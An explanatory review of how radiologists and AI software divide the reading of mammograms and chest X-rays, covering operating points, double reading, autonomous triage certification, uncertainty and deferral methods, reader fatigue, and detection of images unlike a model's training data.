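# Human review of AI-flagged medical images: how radiologists handle edge cases and inputs outside a model's training data

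## How radiologists and AI share the reading of images

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Over the past decade, many have begun to use deep-learning software that is trained on large collections of past images and assesses each new examination, often within minutes. Hospitals use it for chest X-rays and emergency CT scans, and screening programmes use it for mammograms. Breast screening has produced the best evidence on how radiologists and software work together, because programmes invite whole age groups, read every image by the same protocol and can later check which women developed cancer.

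Interest in software that could set aside normal images comes largely from workload, because it would free radiologists to read the others. Most screening images show nothing wrong. Vara, a Berlin company that sells breast-screening AI, puts the normal share at around 97%. The UK also has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there wait more than 30 days for a report.

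### From a score to a decision

For each examination, the model computes a score for how suspicious the image looks. Commercial products add other outputs. For example, the entry for Vara's software on Grand Challenge, a website that catalogues imaging AI, lists a model score, an overlay on the image, a triage recommendation and a draft report.

An AI system classifies an examination as positive when its score is above a threshold, called the operating point, that someone has to set. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more disease. In the GEMINI study of 10,889 women, a screening service in Aberdeen used four operating points that the vendor had fixed in advance (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*).

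Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women for breast cancer and 100 of them have it, a prevalence of 1%. Sensitivity is the share of those 100 whom the AI flags, and specificity is the share of the other 9,900 whom it leaves unflagged. If the programme recalled every flagged woman for further tests, the recall rate would be the share of all 10,000 women who were flagged, and the positive predictive value would be the share of recalled women who have cancer. In this example, a strict threshold for flagging gives 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity, and a looser one gives 95% and 86%.

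| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer, flagged | 90 | 95 |
| Women without cancer, flagged | 396 | 1,386 |
| Recall rate | 4.9% | 14.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.5% | 6.4% |
| Cancers among unflagged women | 10 of 9,514 | 5 of 8,519 |

Finding five more cancers means 990 more false alarms. There are 99 healthy women for every one with cancer, so even a modest error rate among the healthy produces far more false alarms than detected cancers.

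Real figures are close to those in the invented example. In GEMINI, the human readers recalled 4.5% of women, while the AI would have recalled 14.6% at the second of its four operating points. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives positive predictive values for recall of between about 15% and 34% in Denmark, Sweden and Germany, with and without AI. Sensitivity is harder to measure in practice, since nobody knows on the day of screening which of the women sent home have cancer. Researchers have to wait to count the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. De Vries and colleagues, whose programme screens every three years, did not yet have that count when they published.

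### One reader or two

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and makes the decision, which is called single reading. Most other countries with screening programmes use double reading, in which two readers assess every examination. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* explains that the second reader may or may not see the first one's decision. If the two disagree, the case goes to arbitration for a further human decision. Some programmes also send every suspected cancer to arbitration.

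Two radiologists reading an image independently catch more than one does, because a reader who has not seen a colleague's opinion is less likely to repeat the colleague's oversight. Double reading also doubles the work, and Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, note that the vast majority of this work goes into examinations that prove negative. In screening, a single read takes about a minute on average. At Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, one radiologist or trainee would spend three to four minutes on a chest X-ray, and trainees did much of the reading at night with limited senior oversight, according to Oxipit, a Lithuanian company that supplies the hospital with AI.

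### Why a case reaches a person

After software sorts the images, an examination can reach a human reader for four reasons. The most obvious is that the software finds it suspicious, meaning its score is above the operating point.

The work can also be divided by how certain the AI is. Oxipit's chest X-ray product, ChestLink, issues a report by itself only when it is highly certain that the film is normal, and passes films to a radiologist when its confidence is medium. Handing cases over in this way is called deferral.

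An image may also be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differs from the model's training data in patient, disease, equipment or technique. This is a separate problem from uncertainty. A model can give a middling score to an ambiguous lump on an ordinary mammogram even if it was trained on thousands of similar images, but it can give an image from a new type of scanner any score, including a very low one. A system therefore needs a way to detect OOD images that doesn't rely on the score.

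Finally, the software may not process the examination. In GEMINI, the AI did not read 1,260 examinations, about a tenth of those it received, because they met its exclusion criteria. The images of another 4,992 women never reached the AI because an old coding error made the mammographers' sessions time out after 30 minutes of inactivity. People read all of these in the usual way. Headline results tend to leave this group out, and de Vries and colleagues note that their reported gains do not apply to women whose images the AI cannot read. Exclusion criteria probably also keep out some unfamiliar images, since they bar examinations outside the tool's intended use.

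The most troublesome mistakes are among the cases that go unflagged. An uncertainty flag will not catch a confident error, which is a wrong output that the model gives with high confidence, such as a very low score for a mammogram that contains a cancer. Yao and Chae discuss a study of 30,724 Norwegian screening examinations in which Moshina and colleagues simulated a system that sent only the high-scoring ones to a radiologist. The system would have reduced human reading by about 70%, but it would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that the programme's own readers had found. The workflow determines whether anyone has a chance to catch such a cancer.

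### The workflows in use

The least intrusive way to use AI is to reorder the worklist. Radiologists still report every image, but they see the ones the AI flags as suspicious first. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) summarizes the effect on reporting times. In one simulation, the average delay for critical findings on chest X-rays fell from 11.2 days to 2.7. The gain was smaller in a live deployment, where the mean time to a report for CT scans showing a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) fell from 59.9 minutes to 47.6. An image that the AI wrongly scores low moves down the queue, and another simulation found that the longest waits could grow unless the hospital added safeguards.

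*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a variant that a polyclinic in Singapore has used since January 2025. Radiologists report films the AI marks as abnormal the same day, and those it marks as normal by the following day. The patient's own doctor may act on a film marked normal before the radiologist's report arrives, so for some hours only the AI and a non-specialist have checked it.

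Decision support, in which the AI's marks and scores appear while the radiologist reads, is more common. Sectra (2026), a Swedish imaging company that agreed in March to buy Oxipit, says that most radiology AI works this way and replaces no part of the reporting.

AI can save more work in double reading, because it can replace the second reader. In one widely studied design, it does so only when its output matches the first reader's decision, and a second person reads the remaining examinations. The *Human–AI interaction* review cites a simulation on more than 280,000 mammography examinations, which suggested that this design could remove up to 87% of second human readings. De Vries and colleagues simulated two versions on the GEMINI data. In one, the AI replaced the second reader whenever its output matched the first reader's decision, at its strictest operating point. Total workload fell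 by 44%, but one cancer that routine reading had found was missed. In the other, the AI replaced the second reader only when its output and the first reader's decision were both against recall, at a more sensitive operating point. Workload fell by 37%, and no cancer that routine reading had found was missed. These simulations rest on the large assumption that first readers would behave the same way if they knew that no colleague would read after them.

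The AI can also read the images after both humans, as an additional reader meant to find more disease. In GEMINI, which ran this arrangement live, the AI flagged 1,345 examinations that double reading had not recalled. Arbitrators reviewed them, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. Used alone, this arrangement adds work (about 6% in GEMINI).

Other programmes use the AI's risk score to decide how many radiologists read each examination. Low-risk examinations go to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, as in the Swedish MASAI trial, where about 90% went to a single reader. The German PRAIM study used a different design, in which the AI tags clearly normal examinations in the worklist. It also has a safety net, an alert that appears only after a radiologist reads an examination as normal when the AI rated it highly suspicious. In both designs a radiologist still opens every image,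 but may well look more briefly at those tagged "normal".

### Reporting with no radiologist

In autonomous triage, the AI reports clearly normal examinations without a radiologist reading them and sends all others to a radiologist. Vara (2026) announced on 2 September 2026 that its software had received a CE certificate for this use, which allows the company to sell it in the European Union. The certificate covers organised population screening but not women who come to a clinic with symptoms. At least one radiologist must read every examination that the AI does not classify as clearly normal. Vara attributes the approval mainly to a monitoring system that returns a site to full human reading when performance signals go outside set limits.

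The PRAIM study, which Vara cites as evidence, supports the certificate less directly than the announcement suggests because radiologists read every mammogram in it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes this and calls AI-supported double reading a different mode from the one now approved. PRAIM's results therefore cannot establish how many cancers would go unread under autonomous triage.

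Vara's certificate is a first only for breast imaging. ChestLink holds a certificate of the same class for reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*. It received its CE mark in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. Its use since then suggests that such certificates change practice slowly. Leiden tested ChestLink on about 20,000 films and found, by Oxipit's account, that it could report 15–20% of them as normal with 99.9% sensitivity. About half of the hospital's chest X-rays are normal, so the software would clear well under half of the normal films and leave the rest to radiologists. Leiden has not let it report alone, because a physician must still validate each result before release.

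Such low yields are typical. Nash and colleagues report that studies setting the threshold for autonomous use reach sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28–67%. UK regulations on medical radiation currently require a human to sign the report, which rules out autonomous use there.

In a December 2025 debate covered in Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, the chest radiologist Warren Gefter argued against full autonomy but said that AI was already reading images autonomously in narrow tasks: identifying normal chest X-rays, and screening for tuberculosis in places with many cases and few resources.

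Breast screening is at an earlier stage. Vara itself wrote in September that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow", and any rollout depends on national guidelines. No programme appears to have announced adoption by early December 2026. England has just launched EDITH, a £10 million trial of AI-assisted reading that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Ireland's health service was still "exploring" the technology in October, according to The Irish Times's *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

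De Vries and colleagues list other places where AI is already routine, including the Danish capital region, where reading workload has fallen by a third, and some clinics in Hungary and the United States. Vara says more than half of Germany's national programme uses its software, though The Next Web found figures ranging from roughly 50% to more than 60% in the company's own documents.

In most of these places a radiologist still sees every image. Whether radiologists spend their day mainly on flagged cases so far depends on their role. Where the AI's score decides which examinations get a second reader, second readers and arbitrators already work mostly on examinations the software has picked out, while first readers still read large numbers of normal ones.

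## How a model selects cases for human review

A selection rule uses the model's output to determine whether the software or a person decides the result of an examination. The simplest rules use only the suspicion score. More complex rules also estimate how reliable that score is, or how well a human reader would do with the same case.

### Two thresholds and a middle band

With a single threshold, software can only sort examinations into positive and negative. With two, it can close cases that score below the lower threshold, recall women who score above the upper one, and leave the rest to a reader. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls the two automatic steps rule-out and rule-in. A programme can also use just one of these steps, as autonomous triage does with rule-out.

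How well such a system works depends on whether the AI and the radiologist make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 women in a screening round have cancer, a radiologist reading every scan would find 85 of the cancers, and the AI dismisses five of the 100. If all five are among the 15 that the radiologist would have missed, the total found is still 85. If the AI's misses are unrelated to the radiologist's, the radiologist would have found about four of the five, so the total drops to about 81.

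Among healthy women, the effect is the opposite. Suppose the radiologist would wrongly recall 50 out of 1,000 healthy women, and the AI dismisses 600. If their false alarms are unrelated, the AI prevents about 30 of the 50 false recalls. If the AI gives high scores to exactly the women the radiologist would wrongly recall, it prevents none. Mastrianni and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for several common ways of modelling two correlated tests, and find it in three sets of mammography data. For rule-in, both effects reverse, because an automatic recall catches an additional cancer only if the radiologist would have missed it. This matters to buyers because an AI whose mistakes differ from a radiologist's can be a good extra reader but, for the same reason, a riskier filter.

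The position of the lower threshold matters just as much. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* retrospectively analysed 122,969 examinations from Norway's screening programme, which an AI had scored from 1 to 10. Double reading had found cancer in 0.61% of them. Reading only the examinations that scored 6 to 10 would have halved the reading and still found cancer in 0.60%. Reading only those that scored 10 would have lowered the figure to 0.53%, or roughly 100 fewer cancers out of 750. These estimates rise to 0.63% and 0.56% if readers had also caught every interval cancer that the two scenarios would have sent to a consensus meeting, but it is unknown whether they would have.

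A middle band can be very large and contain little disease. Chen and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran a commercial system on 26,693 digital mammograms taken between 2010 and 2019. The system labels each examination low, intermediate or elevated risk, and the team checked the labels against cancers diagnosed within a year. *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (Imaging Technology News, 2025) compares the system with the radiologists who originally read the images.

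| | Sensitivity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 7.2% |
| AI, counting only elevated risk as positive | 74.4% | 14.0% |
| AI, counting intermediate and elevated risk as positive | 94.0% | 41.8% |

*Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports 3,625 false positives in the elevated category and 7,365 in the intermediate category. Based on the published rates, the intermediate category held about a fifth of the cancers, or roughly 30 among some 7,400 examinations. A reviewer would find cancer in roughly one of every 250 intermediate cases, compared with about one in 30 elevated cases. Ignoring the intermediate category would miss those 30 or so cancers, while recalling everyone in it would mean thousands of needless tests. Chen's team warned that automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine against the evidence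 in the image, could push radiologists toward such widespread recall even if they tried to be selective.

The same study provides some evidence that low scores are reliable, but the rarity of cancer among the women weakens it. The AI rated 58.2% of the mammograms low risk, and at either threshold at least 99.8% of the women it classified as negative had no cancer diagnosed within the year. However, only about 0.6% of all the women had cancer, so a system that classified everyone as negative would have been right about 99.4% of the time.

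### Measuring uncertainty

A score in the middle of the scale already suggests doubt. Entropy puts a number on it. If the model gives a probability p that an examination shows cancer, the entropy of that output, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a score of 0.5, the two entropy terms are 0.5 each and add up to 1 bit, the highest possible value. At a score of 0.02, they are 0.113 and 0.029, which add up to about 0.14 bits. A system that refers every case above 0.5 bits would send the first examination to a radiologist but not the second.

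Now suppose the second woman has cancer. The entropy is still 0.14 bits, because the formula uses only the score, so the system dismisses her case along with those of thousands of healthy women who scored the same. This is the confident error described in the previous section. Lowering the entropy limit is a poor remedy, because to catch her cancer the system would have to send radiologists every case with a score of 0.02, and most of the saving in work would disappear.

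When a model produces one score per examination, selecting cases with high entropy is the same as selecting those with scores in a middle band. Entropy exceeds 0.5 bits only when the score is between 0.11 and 0.89. The calculation also assumes that scores are true probabilities, so that about 20% of women who score 0.2 have cancer, but this is often not the case. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, note that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. They don't treat their own model's scores as probabilities, because they trained it on batches with far more cancers than a real screening population has. In a population where six women in 1,000 have cancer, a true probability of 0.5 would be alarmingly high rather than borderline.

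Developers can get more information by comparing several predictions for the same examination. They may train several models separately, or run one model many times with parts of it switched off at random. Suppose two of five models give an examination a score of 0.9 and the other three give it 0.1. The average score, 0.42, has an entropy of 0.98 bits, but each model's own score has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference, about 0.51 bits, measures how much the models disagree. If all five had given 0.42, the entropy of the average would be the same, but the disagreement would be zero.

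The two cases call for different remedies. When every model gives a score near 0.42, the image is probably ambiguous and more training data may not help. Strong disagreement suggests that the training data did not establish how to classify such images. An earlier Dutch study, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion class*, set out to compare the two approaches on 6,477 suspicious regions, using the spread of a model's repeated outputs and the entropy of their average. Neither measure can reveal a mistake that all the models share. Models trained on the same archive may well share many mistakes, so five scores of 0.02 for a woman with cancer are as misleading as one.

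Conformal prediction also sends a middle band of scores to a person, but it uses past cases with known outcomes to set thresholds that guarantee error limits chosen in advance. For example, a designer could rank the scores of 199 women known to have cancer, none of them used in training, and have the model dismiss only women who score below the tenth-lowest. A new woman with cancer is equally likely to fall into any of the 200 possible places in the ranking, so her chance of scoring below the threshold is 10 in 200, or 5%. Repeating the procedure with healthy women gives an upper threshold, above which at most 5% of healthy women will score. Cases between the two thresholds go to a person because the method cannot exclude either answer.

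The guarantee has to apply specifically to women with cancer. If 1% of women have cancer, a guarantee of being correct for 99% of all women is useless, because calling everyone normal would satisfy it. The example therefore ranks the cancers separately. Even then, the 5% is an average over many women with cancer, and a rare type of tumour could fall below the threshold far more often.

The argument also assumes exchangeability, which means that the new cases must resemble the old ones as closely as if someone had shuffled them together. A new scanner breaks this assumption, and the method does not detect the change.

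Shafie and colleagues set an upper limit on the cancer rate among the women whom the software dismisses. They count the cancers among dismissed cases with known outcomes and calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound, which holds with 99% confidence. A tight limit requires a lot of data. If the software dismisses 1,000 women and none has cancer, the bound is still 0.46%, which is not far below the cancer rate in many whole screening populations. Counting every image separately would make the limit look tighter than it is, because the four or more images from one woman aren't independent evidence.

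The team's own method brings the dismissal threshold into training. The software recalculates the threshold during training and penalises the model whenever an image with cancer scores close to it. On 5,997 Canadian screening cases, the resulting model could dismiss 19.7% while keeping 98% of the cancers, a target that the same model missed with ordinary training. On a set of 11,913 American and Australian examinations with extra cancers added, the share it could dismiss rose from 7.0% to 14.3%. When trained on that second set, the model dismissed 13.0% of the Canadian cases. These shares are about as low as ChestLink's at Leiden.

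### Letting the AI decide only when it is certain

Verboom and colleagues (2025), in the Netherlands, tested how much work an uncertainty measure could save in breast screening. The study, described in the Radiological Society of North America's announcement *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), covered 41,469 examinations from Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. For each examination, the model produced a malignancy score from 1 to 100 and a separate estimate of its uncertainty.

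*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* compares eight ways to calculate a model's uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the model's averaged output for the most suspicious region in the images. Simple measures did at least as well as those that required running the model many times.

The strategy used two thresholds, one for uncertainty and one for malignancy. If the uncertainty exceeded its threshold, two radiologists read the examination regardless of its malignancy score. Otherwise, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers set both thresholds using data from half the women and tested them on the other half.

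The AI settled 38.1% of the examinations and left 61.9% to double reading. The strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when radiologists double-read every examination. The recall rate would have stayed at just under 24 women per 1,000. Without the uncertainty estimate, using the malignancy score alone, radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of the examinations to keep both rates steady. Using the AI with no radiologist, at a threshold that kept the cancer detection rate the same, would have more than doubled recalls to 52.8 per 1,000.

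The model was more accurate on cases classed as certain, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for uncertain ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen examination with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. One cancer that the programme had found would still have been missed. A 52-year-old woman had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, but the AI gave her a malignancy score of 30 with an uncertainty low enough to count as certain. The first radiologist had also called the affected breast normal, and the programme recalled her only because a second radiologist disagreed.

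It may be no coincidence that the same image misled both the AI and a radiologist. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations that the AI was less certain about. Dense breasts, which are hard for people to read too because white tissue can hide a tumour, were more common among these examinations. Referring these examinations to radiologists still made sense, since they found more of the cancers in this group than the AI did at the same specificity. But a planner who estimated the benefit from radiologists' average accuracy would overestimate it, because radiologists are less accurate than usual on the cases they are sent.

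Cancer was also no more common among uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) than among certain ones (9.8 per 1,000). Selecting cases by uncertainty gave reviewers harder images with about the usual rate of cancer, whereas selecting by suspicion gives them more cancers per 100 readings.

The saving could be smaller in practice for several reasons. Difficult images probably take longer to read, so reading 38% fewer examinations may save less than 38% of the time, and the study did not measure reading times. The radiologists had also made their decisions years earlier, while reading the ordinary mix of cases and without knowing that an AI might take over the easier ones. All the images came from one screening unit that used one manufacturer's machines.

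The AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions by itself, which many women might not accept. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications* (2025) quotes the researchers' proposal that the AI act alone only on confident low scores and radiologists read everything else. The AI would have decided fewer than five of the 24 recalls per 1,000 women, so giving those to radiologists would raise the share of examinations that people read by only about half a percentage point. Radiologists would then review every examination before a woman was recalled, but nobody would check the examinations that the AI confidently dismissed.

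### Learning when to hand over

Handing a case to a human reader helps only if the reader is likely to do better than the AI, but an uncertainty measure describes the AI alone. In learned deferral, developers train a second model, the router, on past cases with known outcomes to estimate how often the AI and the reader each make mistakes on cases similar to the new one.

The rule itself follows from comparing two costs. Write e_AI(x) for the probability that the AI errs on case x, e_H(x) for the probability that the human reader errs on it, and c for the cost of the reader's time, measured in errors. If the AI decides, the expected cost is e_AI(x). If the reader decides, it is e_H(x) + c. Choosing the cheaper option for each case gives the lowest total, so the system should defer when

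e_AI(x) > e_H(x) + c

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) state the same rule in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, but without accounting for time. The AI defers a case if the reader is at least as likely as the AI to be right. In screening, a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm, so a real system would have to weight the two kinds of error differently.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, 800 straightforward and 200 harder. The AI errs on 2% of the straightforward films and 20% of the harder ones, while the radiologist errs on 4% and 8%. The hospital sets c at 0.02, meaning it will accept up to 50 radiologist readings to avoid one error. The AI keeps the straightforward films, since 2% is less than 4% plus 2%, and the radiologist gets the harder ones, since 20% is more than 8% plus 2%. Each makes 16 errors, and the total of 32 is lower than if either had read all the films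 alone.

Now suppose the radiologist errs on 22% of the harder films, perhaps because they are hard for people in the same way, or because reading only hard films is tiring. The AI's 20% is now less than 22% plus 2%, so the AI should keep these films as well. A router that still uses the old estimate will continue to defer them.

| Errors in 1,000 films | Radiologist errs on 8% of harder films | Radiologist errs on 22% of harder films |
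|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 56 | 56 |
| Radiologist alone | 48 | 76 |
| Deferring the harder films | 32 | 60 |

In the second case, the AI is unchanged, but the hospital pays for 200 readings and ends up with four more errors than if it had used the AI alone. So before using the rule, a hospital needs to know how accurate its readers are on the deferred cases, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't measure that.

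Learned deferral's one real advantage over entropy is that it can catch confident errors that recur. If past cases show that the AI often misses fractures while giving them low scores, a router can learn to send questions about fractures to a person, however confident the output. The router has no basis for catching new kinds of confident error.

Researchers at Google and several partner institutions presented CoDoC, an early system of this kind, in 2023. It learned from each case's AI score, clinician opinion and true diagnosis. On British screening mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial AI products tested. CoDoC used the AI's score to choose which cases to send to clinicians, so it could not distinguish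 a cancer with a very low score from other cases with the same score.

Most later research on deferral simulated the human reader. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real readings, and appears to be the first such test in which the router could also choose whether the radiologist saw the AI's output. Sun, Strong and Noble describe their work as the first in medical imaging to use real readings, but that claim is too broad because CoDoC had already used clinicians' opinions.

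The data were 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read both with and without the AI's output. The task was to decide whether each of 14 findings, such as a fracture or fluid around the lung, was present. No single radiologist had read enough X-rays to train a router, so the team pooled the readings into one composite reader. Accuracy was 0.920 for the AI, 0.919 for the composite reader alone and 0.923 for the composite reader who saw the AI's output.

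Ordinary deferral, in which the router chooses between the AI and a reader working without it, reached an accuracy of 0.920, which was no improvement. When the router could also choose a reader who had seen the AI's output, accuracy rose to 0.975, with 38% of decisions going to a reader. Showing radiologists the AI's answer helps with some findings but not others, and the router could show it selectively.

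The router had not learned to recognise difficult or strange images. A router whose only input was the name of the finding also reached an accuracy of 0.975. Such a router has to treat every film alike when the question is, say, whether the heart is enlarged, so its policy is a list of 14 fixed choices, one per finding. Adding general image features to its input lowered accuracy to 0.944, and features tailored to each finding brought it back only to 0.961. The result is useful for deciding which questions to give to whom, but it is not evidence that a router can pick out an edge case.

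It is odd that a third option should help so much, because with only two options, a router given the finding and the AI's output did no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two-option router overfitted, meaning that it learned chance patterns in a small dataset. They repeated the comparison on two larger collections of chest X-rays, where two-option deferral did beat both the AI and the reader, and the three-option version did better still (0.988 against 0.950 on one, 0.969 against 0.953 on the other). However, the team had to simulate the readers who saw AI output in those tests, and a composite of several radiologists may be more consistent than the one person on duty at night.

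### When the reader's accuracy changes

The deferral rule treats e_H(x) as a fixed property of the case. Three papers from 2026 question this because readers get tired, their accuracy varies over the day and week, and the deferred cases may affect how readers judge.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for how reviewing each case affects the reader's accuracy on later ones. It measures workload by counting the cases deferred to the reader. The reader's accuracy first rises a little as they warm up, then falls towards a floor as the count grows. The router therefore has to reserve the reader for the cases that matter most, while keeping the number it sends within upper and lower limits.

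This method beat deferral rules that ignored fatigue at every division of work the team tried. But no radiologist took part, and the images were everyday photographs and microscope pictures. On slides of colon tissue, the simulated readers started at 80–90% accuracy, peaked above 90% and then fell towards 60–70%. Their fatigue depended only on how many cases they had seen, not on how hard the cases were. The experiments show that a router can exploit a fatigue pattern when one exists, but they don't measure how strongly fatigue affects radiologists at work.

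There is some evidence that readers' accuracy varies. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their router learns how accuracy usually changes over time and updates its estimate from the reader's recent results. They tested it on the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, whose accuracy declined through each working day and recovered less and less as the week went on. The average AUC for the AI and the simulated reader together rose from 0.792 with ordinary deferral to 0.837 with their router. They based the shape of the decline on a study of trainee radiologists but exaggerated it to make differences between methods visible, so the result doesn't predict how much a hospital would gain.

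Updating from recent results would be difficult in screening, where it may take years to learn whether a case was rightly dismissed. The lack of feedback may matter less than expected, since in the team's tests on everyday photographs, withholding all feedback reduced performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. The usual pattern over time provided most of the information, and feedback helped more when the simulated reader departed from that pattern. The system also receives a reader's results only on deferred cases, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that the radiologist has recovered.

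Another concern with both methods is that the AI takes over more cases, including hard ones, when the router's estimate of the reader's performance drops. If two patients had the same ambiguous image, a radiologist could decide the case read at nine in the morning and the AI the one read at five in the afternoon. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces human oversight if the AI is wrong, and they want readers to be able to overrule it.

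Deferral can also affect readers by changing the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined which cases deferral rules select. In one collection of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When three rules each deferred a tenth of the films, they picked out between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax. A deferred film was four to five times as likely to show one as an average film. A hospital would partly want this, but it also means that reviewers work with a very different mix of cases from the one they trained on.

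The team then tested how a lopsided mix affects people's classifications, using pictures of galaxies, which people can classify without medical training. Each of 226 participants classified 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. The pictures were 90% smooth for some participants, 50% for others and 10% for the rest. People did worse on whichever type was common. They classified 62% of smooth galaxies correctly when most of the pictures were smooth, 72% when the mix was even and 79% when smooth ones were rare.

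This is the reverse of a well-known problem in visual search, in which people overlook a target because it is rare. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers after a long run of the same one. In the lopsided groups, the longer the run, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched, though the team calls this analysis exploratory. The team suggests, as one remedy, telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed.

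Radiologists may not behave like these participants, who were new to the task, received no feedback and had no reason to expect any particular mix of images. Studies of radiologists, covered in a later section, are better evidence of how a changed caseload affects them. The galaxy experiment also provides little evidence about unusual images, because the researchers had removed pictures with odd viewing angles or atypical features beforehand.

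## Images unlike those the model was trained on

Uncertainty measures can fail completely on OOD images because of how a classifier works. Training draws a boundary between two groups of images, and a new image's score depends on which side of the boundary it falls and how far away. Suppose a model measures a single feature x, which is about 2 in normal images and about 4 in images with cancer, and calculates its score as

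p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 3)))

A normal image at x = 2 scores 0.12, and one with cancer at x = 4 scores 0.88. An ambiguous image at x = 3 scores 0.5, so any uncertainty measure will flag it. An image at x = 10 is far out on the cancer side, so it scores 0.999999. That output is more certain than the one for a typical cancer, even though no training image had a value near 10.

A real model can be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested a model that names the surgical instruments in videos of gall bladder operations. When it labelled an instrument a "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 79% in those videos and 94% in videos of robotic kidney surgery in pigs, which show different instruments.

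The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Australian company Harrison.ai, describes a test using a realistic chest X-ray, made with an image generator, that showed an apple in the chest. The company's report-writing model identified the apple as a left breast prosthesis and, when challenged, repeated that answer with high confidence. The company calls the error reasonable because the two objects look alike on an X-ray. They do, but the high confidence could still mislead a reviewer who relied on it. The model's confidence was lower on one of Wilhelm Röntgen's first X-rays, of a hand, at 0.76 compared with about 0.80 on ordinary films, but few readers would notice so small a difference.

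### Kinds of unfamiliar image

In the simplest cases, a clerical error sends a model the wrong kind of image. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, say that one common failure in deployment is a routing error, in which a hospital's image archive sends scans of other body parts to lung software. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* gives the example of a limb X-ray uploaded to a chest model by mistake. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that retinal imaging software can receive photographs of the outside of the eye, or even chest X-rays, and may still produce a probability of disease. A wrong view, such as a chest X-ray taken from the side instead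 of the front, is a milder version of the same problem.

Other images show the right body part but look unusual because of breast implants, metal rods in bones, blurring or bad positioning. The patient may also be unlike those the model was trained on, such as a child whose X-ray goes to software developed on adults.

An image of a rare disease may be technically perfect even though the model's training data included few or no examples of the disease. Similar gaps can arise when a product isn't certified for a type of lesion. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* examined 16 certified products for assessing lung nodules, and none had certified support for cystic lesions or lesions inside the airways. Two of the four sets of recommendations it used for comparison cover both. Scans with such lesions are otherwise ordinary, so the software can process them and mark other nodules, but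 the radiologist has to find and assess the cystic or airway lesions unaided.

Researchers also grade unfamiliar images by how far they are from the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues use three grades. In their brain-scan tests, the model had learned to tell Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing on one type of MRI (magnetic resonance imaging). The same type of scan from a different machine is a covariate shift: the images look different, but the possible diagnoses are the same. A scan showing a stroke is near-OOD (out-of-distribution), because it resembles the training images but shows a disease that the model has no category for. An MRI of the heart is far-OOD.

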